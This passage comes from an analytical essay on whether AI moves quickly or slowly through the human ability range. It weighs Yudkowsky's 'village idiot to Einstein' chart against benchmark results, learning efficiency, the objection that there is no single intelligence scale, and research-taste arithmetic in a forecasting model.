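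Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris, disagreed that progress had slowed. He argued that measures such as the length of task models can complete had kept rising steadily after developers stopped relying mainly on bigger base models, perhaps a little faster than before. In his view, performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the computation used.

Another participant suggested that Ruthenis and Greenblatt mostly agreed on the facts but were considering different spans of time, with Ruthenis thinking of one training run and Greenblatt of a series of models over several years. Yudkowsky himself has said that any process looks continuous "if you zoom in close enough".

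Later results fit poorly with Ruthenis's explanation. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't need examples of brilliant human thinking, and it took models past the best human programmers. Models also now produce the expert examples that were expected to be hard to collect. NVIDIA's small programming model more than doubled its score on IOI 2025 problems after imitating solutions written by another company's model. If a shortage of clever human text were the main obstacle, progress should have levelled off near the top of the human range.

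Ruthenis could reply that these models still start from human text, and that the argument was always about a different kind of AI. That reply would make the argument hard to test, because it excludes every existing system. The evidence against the argument would be a general AI that learned without human text and still took years to go from weak to strong human performance.

Greenblatt's view is also hard to test, because effective compute includes better methods. The jump from GPT-4o to o1-preview needed little extra training computation, so it looks like a clear exception to smooth progress in computation, but by definition the new method counts as added effective compute. The claim can be tested only if someone estimates the value of the new method separately and in advance. If the view is right, AI crosses the human range as fast as developers can multiply their resources, and the similarity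 between human brains has no special role.

### Knowledge in place of intelligence

Another defence separates intelligence from knowledge. Language models know far more than any person, including many procedures for solving problems, and this may make up for weak intelligence. Adding knowledge improves performance more slowly than adding intelligence would, so AI moves slowly through the human range. Small differences between human brains could still explain the difference between a dull person and a genius.

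One way to measure intelligence in this sense is by how much practice a learner needs. A person's chess or Go rating rises much more over a thousand games than a program's. People also seem to need less practice at olympiad problems. A student who attempts ten problems a day for five years makes about 18,000 attempts, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 5.3 million, about 290 times as many. Its base model had already been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

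But developers haven't tried very hard to reduce the number of games, since a program can easily play more against itself. The size of the networks may also matter. Game-playing networks are very roughly a hundred times smaller than language models, which are perhaps 10 to 100 times smaller than the human brain. Larger networks generally learn more from the same amount of data, so a game program 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than a brain would need many more games even if its learning method were as good as the brain's.

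A deeper objection is that intelligence may largely consist of knowledge about how to solve problems. People find it very hard to transfer skills between distant fields, and some Nobel laureates hold foolish opinions outside their own subjects. In experiments, human infants differ from chimpanzees less in raw problem-solving than in how readily they copy others. This view is close to Robin Hanson's side of his debate with Yudkowsky. It would make the success of language models much less surprising, since they acquire an enormous amount of knowledge.

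If the defence from knowledge is right, models should do badly where knowledge is of little use. Their results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, fitted this prediction in March 2026 but no longer did by November. That change is only moderate evidence against the defence, because developers may have trained models on similar puzzles in between. A model that matched a good student after the same amount of reading and practice would be much stronger evidence.

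### Similar designs, different abilities

One participant thought the 2008 post had been prescient about the models themselves. In 2025, the best models and the weaker ones had much the same architecture and training, and differed by adjustments of the kind Yudkowsky called "engine tweaks". The gap between GPT-5 and Llama 4, a much weaker model from Meta, was roughly like the gap between Einstein and the village idiot.

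The comparison fits the claim that weak and strong minds can share a design. But the models also differ substantially in how much computation and data went into them. If two networks with similar designs can differ so much in ability, we can infer little from a shared design about the size of the gap or the work needed to close it. The analogy therefore supports one part of Yudkowsky's argument but weakens the forecast that people drew from it.

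The same participant used the chart to make a bolder prediction, that the resources behind the best models of 2025 would be enough to train and run a superintelligence, given better methods. The fall in the resources needed for olympiad results fits this prediction. SU-01, with 30 billion parameters, reached a gold-medal score that had required an unreleased system from a leading company the year before. But that shows only that developers can reach an existing level with fewer resources. The prediction would look weak if each new advance at the frontier kept needing far more computation than the last, even if later models could match it with much less.

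### Whether there is one scale

All of these arguments assume that it makes sense to say when AI reached the level of the village idiot. One reply to Yudkowsky was that the part of the chart that has aged worst is its axis, which is labelled just "intelligence". Language models were far below a dull person in some abilities and far above Einstein in others, and an average doesn't describe either the weak abilities or the strong ones.

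The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a version of this view. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, predicts that AI will combine superhuman performance with failures that would be bizarre in a person. The record of late 2026 fits that prediction well, since a model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis while the best models still made mistakes on easy questions.

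This objection applies to all three claims that people have taken the chart to make. Without a common scale, there is no general fact about how far intelligence can exceed ours, how far apart two people are, or when AI passes from one person's level to the other's. The objection does not affect claims about performance on particular tasks, which is what the contests measure.

Another participant doubted that AI in 2025 could work as independently and reliably as even the worst members of many professions, although it was better at most of the separate parts of their jobs. If the village-idiot level means being able to replace a person outright, AI may not have reached it by then. In that case the crossing had not begun, and the original forecast could still be right. That position was harder to defend for computer-based work by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 matched or exceeded a professional's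 work on 41% of freelance projects.

A single scale works better for comparing models with one another than for comparing them with people, whose strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern. Epoch AI explained most of the variation in benchmark scores with one number for each model, which would be impossible if AI abilities were completely unrelated. If later models stopped failing in strange ways and had the same pattern of abilities as an able person, Schwitzgebel's objection would be much weaker. So far, the models' best abilities have risen further above human levels while some simple ones have lagged.

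### Research taste in a forecasting model

The width of the human range also matters in models of what happens once AI does AI research. The AI Futures Project's current forecasting model includes research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. It measures AI's taste on the scale of human researchers, in standard deviations (SDs), and assumes that this taste improves as effective compute grows. Better taste yields more progress from the same experiments, which raises effective compute further.

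Invented numbers can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the best researcher in a thousand, who is 3.1 SDs above the median, makes four times as much progress per experiment as the median researcher. If each SD multiplies progress by the same factor, that factor is 4^(1/3.1) = 1.56.

Greenblatt estimates that AI gains about 1 SD for each tenfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows 40-fold a year, which is 1.6 factors of ten, AI's taste improves by 1.6 SDs and progress per experiment doubles in a year. Early progress on Codeforces was much faster, with OpenAI's models climbing 4.1 SDs in nine months, or about 5.5 a year. If taste improved at that rate, progress per experiment would increase more than elevenfold in a year. A forecast of how quickly AI research speeds up therefore depends heavily on which rate the forecaster chooses.

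The contest figure is almost certainly too high for research taste. The introduction of reasoning models accounted for more than a third of the climb, and OpenAI could introduce them only once. Programs can check a programming contest entry within seconds, whereas finding out whether an experiment was worth running may take months. At the contest speed, models would have gained about 1.4 SDs between the two rounds of the *TASTE* test, in August and November 2026. The newer models showed no improvement at picking the better research proposal, although the test could have missed a small one.

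Contest results can't confirm Greenblatt's slower estimate for research taste either, because he based it partly on Codeforces and AIME. The results do show that AI can move several standard deviations through a group of skilled people in a year when developers have a good training signal. For research taste, a forecaster has to guess both how good that signal will be and whether AI will keep gaining at the same rate beyond the best human researcher, where there are no people to calibrate the scale.
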